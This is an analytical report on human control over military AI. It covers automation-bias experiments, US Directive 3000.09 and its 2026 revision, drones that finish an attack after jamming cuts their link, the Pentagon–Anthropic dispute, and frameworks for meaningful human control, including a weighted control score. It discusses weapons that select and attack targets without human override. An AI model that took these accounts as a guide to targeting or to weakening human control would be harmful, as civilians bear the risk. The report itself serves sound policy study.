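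Cadets may still defer on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of cadets with a robot adviser and 48 per cent of those with a human one changed their choice. Almost all of them changed it again when the same adviser recommended protecting civilians. This looks more like ordinary susceptibility to advice than special deference to machines.

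The contrast between Holbrook's participants and the soldiers fits a wider pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did tasks similar to their real jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent.

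That is encouraging about soldiers but not necessarily about Lavender. In the experiments, people judged a dozen or so cases, and nobody had told them to accept the machine's list. By Abraham's account, the Israeli army had given officers sweeping approval to accept Lavender's. Kahn and colleagues point out that when an organisation's procedures have personnel trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than the operator's psychology. If the officers described Gaza correctly, more sceptical approvers would have had little room to act on their doubts.

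### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a popular safeguard. Both Holbrook's and Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this, but in Holbrook's studies most still gave way when the robot disagreed, so the step is not enough by itself. Neither team included a group that saw the advice first, so we do not know how much it helps. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust. For life-or-death decisions, they suggest trying a compulsory pause before the advice appears, or showing it only on request.

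Warnings about reliability have had mixed results. Cadets at West Point changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when testing was unfinished. The young members of the public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases. Holbrook's robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and most deferred to it anyway. These warnings were general, and an uncertainty estimate for each target might work better.

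Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solving maze puzzles relied less on the AI's wrong answers when an explanation made checking much easier. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information removed the soldiers' reluctance to follow the machine. Being more willing to follow the machine is an improvement only if its recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review, warn that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs get people to verify the output independently.

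None of these studies randomly assigned participants to military training, so the cadets' results suggest that training helps but don't prove it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people moderately familiar with AI relied on it most, which is a reason to be wary of short courses. Their participants also changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily obscured aircraft, so it is hard to tell how much the time limits mattered.

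Greater accuracy does not fully solve the problem either, since Hawley's worry about supervising mostly reliable machines has some experimental support. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Would people do better without the machine?

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people also make terrible mistakes unaided. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. Deference can also improve accuracy. Holbrook's laboratory participants were right 72 per cent of the time before hearing from the robot, so they would have done better by always obeying a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time. But if people always obeyed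 the machine, their approval would give civilians no protection beyond what the machine's accuracy already provided.

A fair test would give comparable officers the same past cases, whose facts had been established by later investigation. Some officers would decide alone and others with the machine, and researchers would also score the machine alone. The test would use realistic workloads and deadlines, and count both wrongful approvals and missed lawful targets. If officers with the machine did no better than the machine alone, their approval would not be working as a check. The Australian study made part of this comparison by including videos without labels, but it used mock-up labels and only a few cases.

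Such a test would still not account for the number of targets. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 people a year as lawful targets with an AI system that identifies 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If the humans are wrong 20 per cent of the time and the machine 10 per cent, the humans would wrongly mark 20 people a year and the machine about 1,800. Armies used to be restrained by how few targets they could find, and Shereshevsky worries that AI would remove this restraint even if every target were lawful. He and Yuval Shany, a fellow law scholar, have considered presuming machine-assisted strikes unlawful when expected civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or permitting them only against high-value targets.

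To settle the question for a real war, investigators would need to compare total civilian harm in similar operations with and without these systems, including harm from strikes that would not have happened without a machine to propose them. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such systems or would attack as widely as its human analysts allowed.

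## US Directive 3000.09: human judgement as a design requirement

Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has tried to settle much of the human role in an attack before anyone fires the weapon. Its Directive 3000.09 sets out what engineers must build, what testers must check and which weapons need approval from senior officials. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes it in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update since 2012. Michael Horowitz, his co-author on meaningful human control and by then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

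The directive covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not apply to mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Software like Lavender therefore probably falls outside it.

### What engineers have to build

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", so engineers have to rely on the more specific rules that follow.

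A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A munition cleared to hunt radars in one valley for thirty minutes should stop after thirty minutes, even if it has just detected a possible radar. But the directive sets no maximum for these limits, so a commander could choose a whole province and a whole day.

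The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator must take and which the machine will take. They must also show the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display built to this standard would probably have made clear to the Patriot tactical director in 2003 what readying the launchers would do.

Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. When engineers later change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The directive asks designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and its glossary says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

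### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

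At the first review, officials examine the design and the test plans, including whether the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to other people and objects nearby. At the second, they need test evidence that the weapon's controls, training and tactics let people exercise appropriate judgement. Hawley complained that the Patriot's developers assumed operators would catch the software's mistakes and never checked that assumption. The second review at least gives officials an occasion to ask about it. Lawyers also examine the weapon at both stages. A weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

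Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects ("materiel") rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by targeting objects;
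- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by disabling electronics.

Autonomous weapons that select people as targets cannot be exempted. Exempt weapons must still meet the design and testing rules and pass the ordinary legal review, and the department must document why they qualify.

A Patriot battery firing automatically at incoming missiles would appear to fit the exemption for defending bases, so a new weapon of the same kind could enter service today without senior review. The exemption reflects the argument that some attacks come too fast for a person to approve each shot, but it also relies on an operator who can step in. That safeguard did not save the two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003.

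In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons too, but not the design requirements. Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It also cited a 2019 report that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons, the Pentagon said it could not comment on whether or how it had reviewed them. The public therefore cannot tell whether the review has stopped a dangerous weapon, improved one or mostly gone unused.

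### Judgement instead of control

The United States argues for "judgement" using the same example that Article 36 used to argue for meaningful control, an operator pressing a button. US diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that an operator who reflexively approved whatever the machine recommended could have complete control over a weapon and yet exercise almost no judgement. Both sides agree that such approval is worthless. Article 36 calls for an informed human decision about each attack, while the United States calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require manual control throughout.

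Suppose a commander orders a homing missile fired at a particular warship while a ferry is passing behind it. Nobody steers the missile in flight. Its seeker takes some control away from people, but it also makes the missile more likely to hit the warship, as the commander decided, rather than the ferry. If engineers replaced the seeker with a joystick, the crew would have more control but might carry out the commander's decision less reliably.

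The argument is a good one for a target that a person has already chosen. It is a weaker defence of the directive's wording, because the central clause only requires engineers to design weapons that *allow* judgement. A weapon could meet that requirement and still be used by a commander who barely thinks about the attack. The directive also requires users to take "appropriate care" and follow the laws of war, and it incorporates the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which call for appropriate judgement, but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate as well as having to meet the standard.

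### Decisions made before the attack

If judgement can come before launch, several people can contribute to it. Trabucco divides the work in much the same way, into stages from design to review. Designers might limit a munition to one type of military radar. Planners might then confine it to a valley where scouts have seen no civilians, and an operator might launch it after a last look at the drone footage. The directive gives each of them duties. Commanders, for instance, must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval, so they could not simply send one approved for open desert into a city.

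Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, has taken this idea further under the name "meaningful human command". She is concerned with operations that move too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. Before deployment, while there is time to deliberate, a commander would similarly write an "advance control directive" authorising what the machine may do later. The commander would be responsible for what the directive authorised.

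A commander, like a patient, may not foresee the situation in which the instructions apply. Suppose the valley is empty when the munition launches, and twelve minutes later a family fleeing the fighting stops its van beside the radar truck. The designers, planners and operator may all have judged well on what they knew, but none of them judged whether to strike with the van there. The munition detects radar signals, so it cannot detect the van. This is why Article 36 said that setting the parameters of a mission was not enough.

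Defenders can reply that armies have always acted on old information. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more after someone chooses its target, and a van can stop outside the building in that time. But whoever chose the building could find out who uses it and when the street is busy. When the weapon will find its own target, planners can study only the area and the type of target. That may be enough in open sea but usually not in a town, and the directive leaves reviewers and commanders to draw that distinction themselves.

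### A drone that loses its link

Ukrainian forces use large numbers of small attack drones that pilots steer by live video. Russian jamming often cuts the connection near the target, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Ukrainian manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance. While the connection still works, the pilot marks a target on the screen. Software on the drone then follows that object in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the connection is lost.

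If such a drone is flying at 25 metres per second when jamming cuts its link a kilometre from the target, the pilot cannot see through its camera or call it off for the last 40 seconds of flight. American policy does not bind Ukraine, but under the directive, the Pentagon would classify the same drone based on what the pilot did before losing contact.

| Pilot's last instruction | Category under the directive | Senior review |
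|---|---|---|
| Attack this tank | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Attack any tank in this particular formation | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Attack any tank of this model that you find | Autonomous | Required before development and before fielding |

The difference between the last two rows comes from the directive's definition of a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, while a model of tank does not. The chair of the CCW expert group made a similar distinction in 2026.

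If the pilot marked one tank, the drone does not have to abort just because it loses the link, since the directive treats terminal guidance towards a selected target as semi-autonomous. The drone must still stay within its limits, and if it cannot, it has to break off the attack because nobody can answer a request for input. Suppose the tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out the other side. A simple tracker might switch to the tractor, so engineers need to make the drone detect that it has lost its target and, for example, crash into an empty field. Testers need to try this scenario with the link jammed, because the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

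A drone that searches for a tank by itself has a much harder job than one that only follows a patch of the image a pilot has already identified. It has to recognise a tank, distinguish it from a burnt-out hull and notice whether the crew is trying to surrender. It does not qualify for any exemption from senior review, because it is attacking rather than defending and the jamming has cut it off from its supervisor. Senior officials could still approve it, perhaps for use against armoured vehicles on an abandoned stretch of front for ten minutes at a time.

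There is a serious military case for doing so. Otherwise, an enemy who can jam every link can stop remotely piloted drones altogether, and the alternative may be to shell the whole field. But terminal guidance already solves much of that problem for targets a pilot can find before the link fails. It also leaves a person responsible for having looked at the particular vehicle less than a minute before the strike. The pilot cannot abort if somebody walks into view after the link fails, just as an artillery crew cannot call back a shell it has fired.

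Some designs might combine the two, following the pilot's choice of target while the link works and selecting targets independently once it fails. The 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft that lost communications must not go on to select targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 version has no separate clause on lost communications, but a drone designed to switch in this way would need senior review because it would have an autonomous mode.

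"Fire and forget" munitions, which may find their target only after launch, are harder to classify. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only targets an operator selected. A drone sent to an orchard where a scout has just reported a lone tank would probably qualify. The same drone sent to an orchard that nobody had checked since morning would in effect be looking for its own target. Because the drone is identical in both cases, its category depends in practice on the crew's information and discipline as well as its design. The directive makes commanders responsible for not using a weapon outside its exemption without approval.

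### The policy in December 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, with yearly reviews afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum's main aim is to speed up military use of AI. It also says that systems should be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone flying its last kilometre under jamming would not meet that definition if the corrective action has to come from its pilot.

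Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid rewrite of the directive posed to American troops and their allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons faster or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Others wanted to change the directive's definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring some targeting software under rules that currently apply only to weapons.

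Congress has considered writing the policy into law, which would stop the Pentagon from weakening it on its own. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee put such rules into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The draft would keep the existing review process, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also endorses lethal autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

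The directive's design clause only requires weapons that allow appropriate human judgment, while the committee's draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft would also require systems to permit human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, and record the data and logic behind target selection. Read strictly, the supervision requirement could rule out even a drone that loses its link and then homes in on the tank its pilot chose. Read more loosely, an automatic abort would count as a way to terminate. Like the directive, the draft doesn't define "appropriate", but its details would give a reviewer or a court more specific requirements to check.

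None of this was law by early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a text of the defence bill dated 8 December, had not yet been introduced.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to buy and use many more of these systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new four-star command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and rapidly build up low-cost unmanned forces. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The directive requires that office to set standards for realistic testing and judge whether major systems meet them. Expanding the arsenal while cutting the testing budget could weaken those safeguards even if the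 directive stays the same.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercive action against a prominent American technology firm.

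The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so it did not settle the argument. Its glossary also does not define "fully autonomous". A definition that covered any weapon that selects and attacks targets after activation would include a supervised Patriot in automatic mode, while one limited to weapons that nobody can stop would exclude many systems that the directive calls autonomous.

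The Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide how the country fights. Troops could also be in danger if a supplier disabled a system they depended on. The June memorandum made this national policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

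One reason to let a supplier set limits is that the developer may know better than the buyer where a model is unreliable. The directive itself calls for AI with explicit, well-defined uses and testing within those uses, while a contract allowing "any lawful use" is about as broad as possible. The official reviews are secret, and if they are weak, a supplier's refusal gives the public some protection.

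Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won one court ruling so far. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in late August a federal judge found the measures "illegal and baseless". Anthropic lost a separate case before the federal appeals court in Washington, which the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026) describes as narrower. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September that the government could keep the company out of military contracts. The judges were divided, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

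## Tracking and tracing: a theory of control turned into design methods

The Pentagon has not defined "appropriate" human judgement, and Article 36 left "meaningful" human control almost as vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to state exact conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapting them from philosophical work on free will and moral responsibility. Other researchers have tried to turn human control into design methods, treaty rules and a numerical score.

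### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus because its software mistook it for an armoured personnel carrier. The commander followed the approved procedure and had no reason to expect the error. The programmers did not choose the target, and the testers had tried the weapon on thousands of other vehicles without trouble. Punishing any of them seems unfair if none could have foreseen what happened, yet the army chose to use the weapon and the passengers are dead. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour caused it.

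Such errors are plausible. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, mention image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles when testers tried to fool them.

A court cannot close the responsibility gap by choosing someone to blame. Some forms of civil liability require only that a person caused the harm, but criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect every potential defendant to have a plausible excuse, such as having played a small role in the decision or being unable to test the weapon for every battlefield. They also doubt that state compensation could make up for the lack of a conviction, because it repairs a loss but does not condemn what somebody did.

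The opposite danger is that someone takes the blame without having had real control. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless organisations assign responsibility explicitly. Researchers call that operator's position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

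### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control makes people responsible for ordinary actions. They are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible even if earlier causes fully explain what they do. In their 1998 theory, responsibility depends on "guidance control", which has two parts.

One condition for being fully responsible for an action is that the process behind it responds to reasons. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone collapse in the street, know that he ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. His phobia would keep him inside however good the reason to go out, so he is not fully responsible for staying there.

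The process must also be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond flexibly to reasons, but through a process that someone else put there. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin toss as a method, and so cannot shift responsibility for the result to the coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose this theory partly because it does not base responsibility on a special human power that would be lost once a machine took over part of a decision. They treat the weapon as part of the process by which a commander acts. They can then ask whether that process responds to reasons and whether it belongs to someone, as Fischer and Ravizza did for a single mind.

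### The two conditions

The *tracking* condition adapts the idea of responsiveness to reasons. It requires a system under meaningful human control to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate a person from its effects.

The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a weapon's sensors, this gives two tests:

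- if children were at the target, the system would report children;
- if no children were there, it would not.

These tests concern situations that may never have occurred, so a good record is not enough to pass them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the background rather than the animal.

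A weapon also has to respond to the facts in the way the relevant people's reasons require. If figures at the target who were thought to be children turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons change, and the system should allow a change of plan. The response doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, but somebody has to set a threshold for how reliable it must be for a particular purpose.

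Ownership becomes the *tracing* condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The standard comparison is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving carefully when they crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

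With complex machines, responsibility can trace back to many people. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to find out before the flight whether it will let them do what they ought to do. But the pilot cannot inspect everything and depends on engineers and mechanics to have done their jobs. Designers therefore have a duty to make it possible for pilots to check the system. If designers hide a fault that no pilot could discover, responsibility for a resulting crash may trace back to them.

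### Two invented weapons

A drone might hunt armoured vehicles in a valley all summer, attacking tanks, ignoring tractors and buses, and breaking off if civilians come near or a crew climbs out to surrender. It would meet the tracking condition because its behaviour changes with these facts in the way its commanders and their lawyers would want.

The engineers know that snow on a vehicle's roof confuses the drone, but they assume that commanders will allow for this and do not feel responsible for how the army uses it. The commander accepts that she is responsible for the drone's attacks but, after a short course, believes it works in any weather. Nobody both understands the drone and accepts responsibility for it, so it fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and overconfident commanders and count it as a responsibility gap.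 The gap does no harm over the summer. When the first snow falls, the drone fails the tracking condition too, and the people who could have predicted this do not think grounding the drone is their job.

Imagine a much cruder munition that dives on the largest hot engine it can find within a square kilometre. The officer who launches it helped to test it, knows it cannot tell a tank from a combine harvester, and accepts responsibility for whatever it hits. He wants to destroy only tanks, and he has an hour-old report that there is no farm machinery in the area. Then a farmer drives a harvester into the area and the munition destroys it.

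This weapon meets the tracing condition because investigators can readily identify a person who knew the risk and took it. It fails the tracking condition because the farmer's presence, a decisive reason not to strike, did not change its behaviour.

The same munition might meet the tracking condition in an empty desert, where any engine that large almost certainly belongs to a tank. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the surroundings as something people can design. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane. They also treat institutions as part of what can be designed. An army could fix the summer drone's tracing failure without changing the drone, by training commanders properly and making a named engineer answerable for warning them about snow.

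Researchers have begun to measure these conditions in civilian machines. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two ways of sharing control of a partially automated car by measuring how drivers behave and how much control they feel they have. Both measures are useful because drivers can feel in control of a car when they are not.

### Designing military teams

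*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes methods for building human control into teams of soldiers and robots. Its basic rule is that people make all the moral decisions and machines may only carry them out. It defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, including privacy and safety as well as life, so the rule covers unarmed robots too.

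It can be hard to say whether a machine is carrying out a human decision or making its own. A guided torpedo carries out a decision somebody made when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound has a little more freedom. A robot boat with orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat seems to be making the decision itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues see no sharp boundary and leave it to experts to judge how much room a machine has to interpret its orders.

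Designers begin with *analysis*, establishing what the machine can sense, how predictable it is, and who will make which decisions, with what information and in how much time. They work with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to write scenarios, including ones in which things go wrong, and look for moments when values conflict. For example, sending a robot into a house to search for terrorists sacrifices the residents' privacy for the safety of others, so a person should decide whether it goes in.

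In the *design* phase, they choose when people will exercise control. As with Devitt's advance control directives, deciding before a mission gives people more time to think but less knowledge of the circumstances. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while leaving people able to adjust the plan at the last minute. They offer a set of reusable "team design patterns", which a surveillance drone that may need to fly low over civilians can illustrate:

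- a person watches the drone's pictures and takes over when civilians appear;
- before the flight, a person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone applies the rule;
- a person sets the rule beforehand and can still step in during the flight;
- the drone recognises that the situation is morally sensitive and hands the decision to a person;
- the drone itself weighs thorough searching against privacy.

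Having a person watch the drone risks the problem Hawley found in Patriot crews, who had to supervise a machine that seldom needed intervention. The other patterns require less human attention but a more capable drone. The drone must recognise civilians to apply a rule about them or request help when they appear, so these patterns still depend on tracking. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that the patterns do not guarantee control, and say the technology for machines to make moral decisions is still in its infancy.

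Designers can also confine a system to the conditions in which it behaves acceptably. The TNO team calls these conditions the system's moral operational design domain. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun, can fire by itself at fast incoming missiles, and crews use that mode in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Some weapons have no acceptable conditions of use, which amounts to a ban on them.

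*Evaluation* has three measures. Designers use interviews and questionnaires to find out whether people felt in control. They also check whether those people had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well. Afterwards, they ask team members whether what the team did was ethically appropriate. These measures can disagree, since a crew that trusts its display may feel fully in control while lacking information that would have changed its decision.

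The TNO team tried some of this with eight Dutch soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had damaged a block of flats. In the scenario, soldiers worked in teams of three with five unarmed robot dogs. One team rescued victims while another secretly gathered intelligence on possible attackers. Several soldiers said control mattered but should not add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was friendly.

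At a workshop a week later, the soldiers said that robots should assist while people remained responsible, and that human perception and judgement were still critical in deciding which casualties to treat first. They noticed that a camera 70 centimetres off the ground would miss things a standing person would see. They expected trust in the robots to grow slowly and be easy to lose. The designers turned such comments into new requirements, including less communication and a clearer view of where each robot was.

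This was a useful way to find design flaws early, but it is weak evidence that the methods produce control. Only eight people took part, and none of them had to decide whether a machine should fire. The researchers compared no alternative designs and had not yet committed the teams to any of the patterns. The soldiers' complaint about approvals does expose a conflict, because the most obvious way to give people more control is to ask for their approval more often, which these soldiers did not want.

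### A graded model of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini are more concerned with what the law should require. They start from three things that people must do for control to count as meaningful:

- as a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm;
- as an *accountability attractor*, a person has enough control that a court could fairly convict them if the attack were a crime;
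- as a *moral agency enactor*, a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, which the model requires out of respect for human dignity.

A single rule for every weapon would serve these purposes badly. The Dutch government once argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive for a weapon that searches for hours in a place where civilians may appear. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would outlaw largely uncontroversial defences against incoming shells and missiles. Requiring human supervision of every weapon would not work either, because faster weapons would give supervisors only the illusion of control.

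Their answer is a scale of five levels, adapted from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In an earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini set out the same scale.

| Level | Who does what | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
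| 3 | Software selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack | As an exception, for targets that planners chose in advance, or in places without civilians such as open sea or desert |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it | As an exception, for purely defensive systems aimed at objects, not people |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks targets without further human involvement | Not at all, unless the limits on place and time are extremely tight |

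States would have to agree on each exception and write it as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would describe what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a predictable setting, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it. A weapon's ability to search for long periods, learn from data or move in a swarm would be a reason for stricter control. Anything the exceptions did not mention would stay at level 1 or 2.

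A version of the Harpy can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without human intervention, which puts it at level 5. It is a fairly simple machine, but the enemy could move a radar next to a school while the Harpy is in the air. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box" chosen by an operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it. They point out that this mode was incompatible with Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. That shows the mode was unacceptable in one war fought among civilians, but not that it would be wrong against a tank column in an empty desert.

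The exception for defensive weapons depends on the type of target, so it protects people only if the weapon can recognise that type. The loss of the Tornado to a Patriot battery showed this weakness.

Like the "in the loop" labels, the levels do not measure how well a person uses their power. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, would be at about level 3. To keep approval from becoming a formality, Amoroso and Tamburrini also require training in a weapon's limits, information that operators can understand, and an explanation of why the machine proposes a target.

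Requiring international agreement would stop a government from granting itself exceptions, whereas US officials can change or waive much of Directive 3000.09 on their own. But reaching agreement would be slow. CCW states took 12 years of talks to agree on a description of these weapons, and under a strict default, even an uncontroversial missile defence system would be unlawful until other countries approved the exception.

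### Scoring control

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, put a number on control. They were concerned with software that a state releases to attack computer networks and that selects its own targets and actions. Each system gets a mark between 0 and 1 on five dimensions: how well the state understands it (U), can predict what it will attack (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T), and can audit its actions afterwards (A). The total is a weighted sum:

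score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Override has the largest weight. Even so, take a weapon with full marks for everything else and no means whatever of stopping it:

(0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.30 × 0) + (0.10 × 1) + (0.10 × 1) = 0.70

The weapon's full mark for time means little, because hours of warning are useless to people who cannot intervene. But its score of 0.70 is higher than that of any of the eleven real cyber operations that Nayak and colleagues assessed, which scored from 0.19 to 0.66. The highest of these was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept hidden access to American infrastructure for years.

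Whether 0.70 is good enough depends on a threshold, which rises with the danger to civilians:

threshold = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the possible target that looks most civilian is civilian, and R is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. The paper sets R at 15 for illustration, which makes the second term 0.28. If π is 0.85, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875, and the weapon that nobody can stop fails. If π is 0.60, the threshold is 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70, and the weapon meets it, even though no careful commander would attack a target with a 60 per cent chance of being civilian.

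Nayak and colleagues noticed that a system can pass overall despite a weak dimension. In their example, a system with 0.60 for override and full marks on every other dimension scores 0.88, which clears the 0.875 threshold even though its override is far too weak. They therefore also check each dimension separately. Override must reach 1 − 1/R, or about 0.93, and every other dimension must reach π. A weapon without an override always fails this check.

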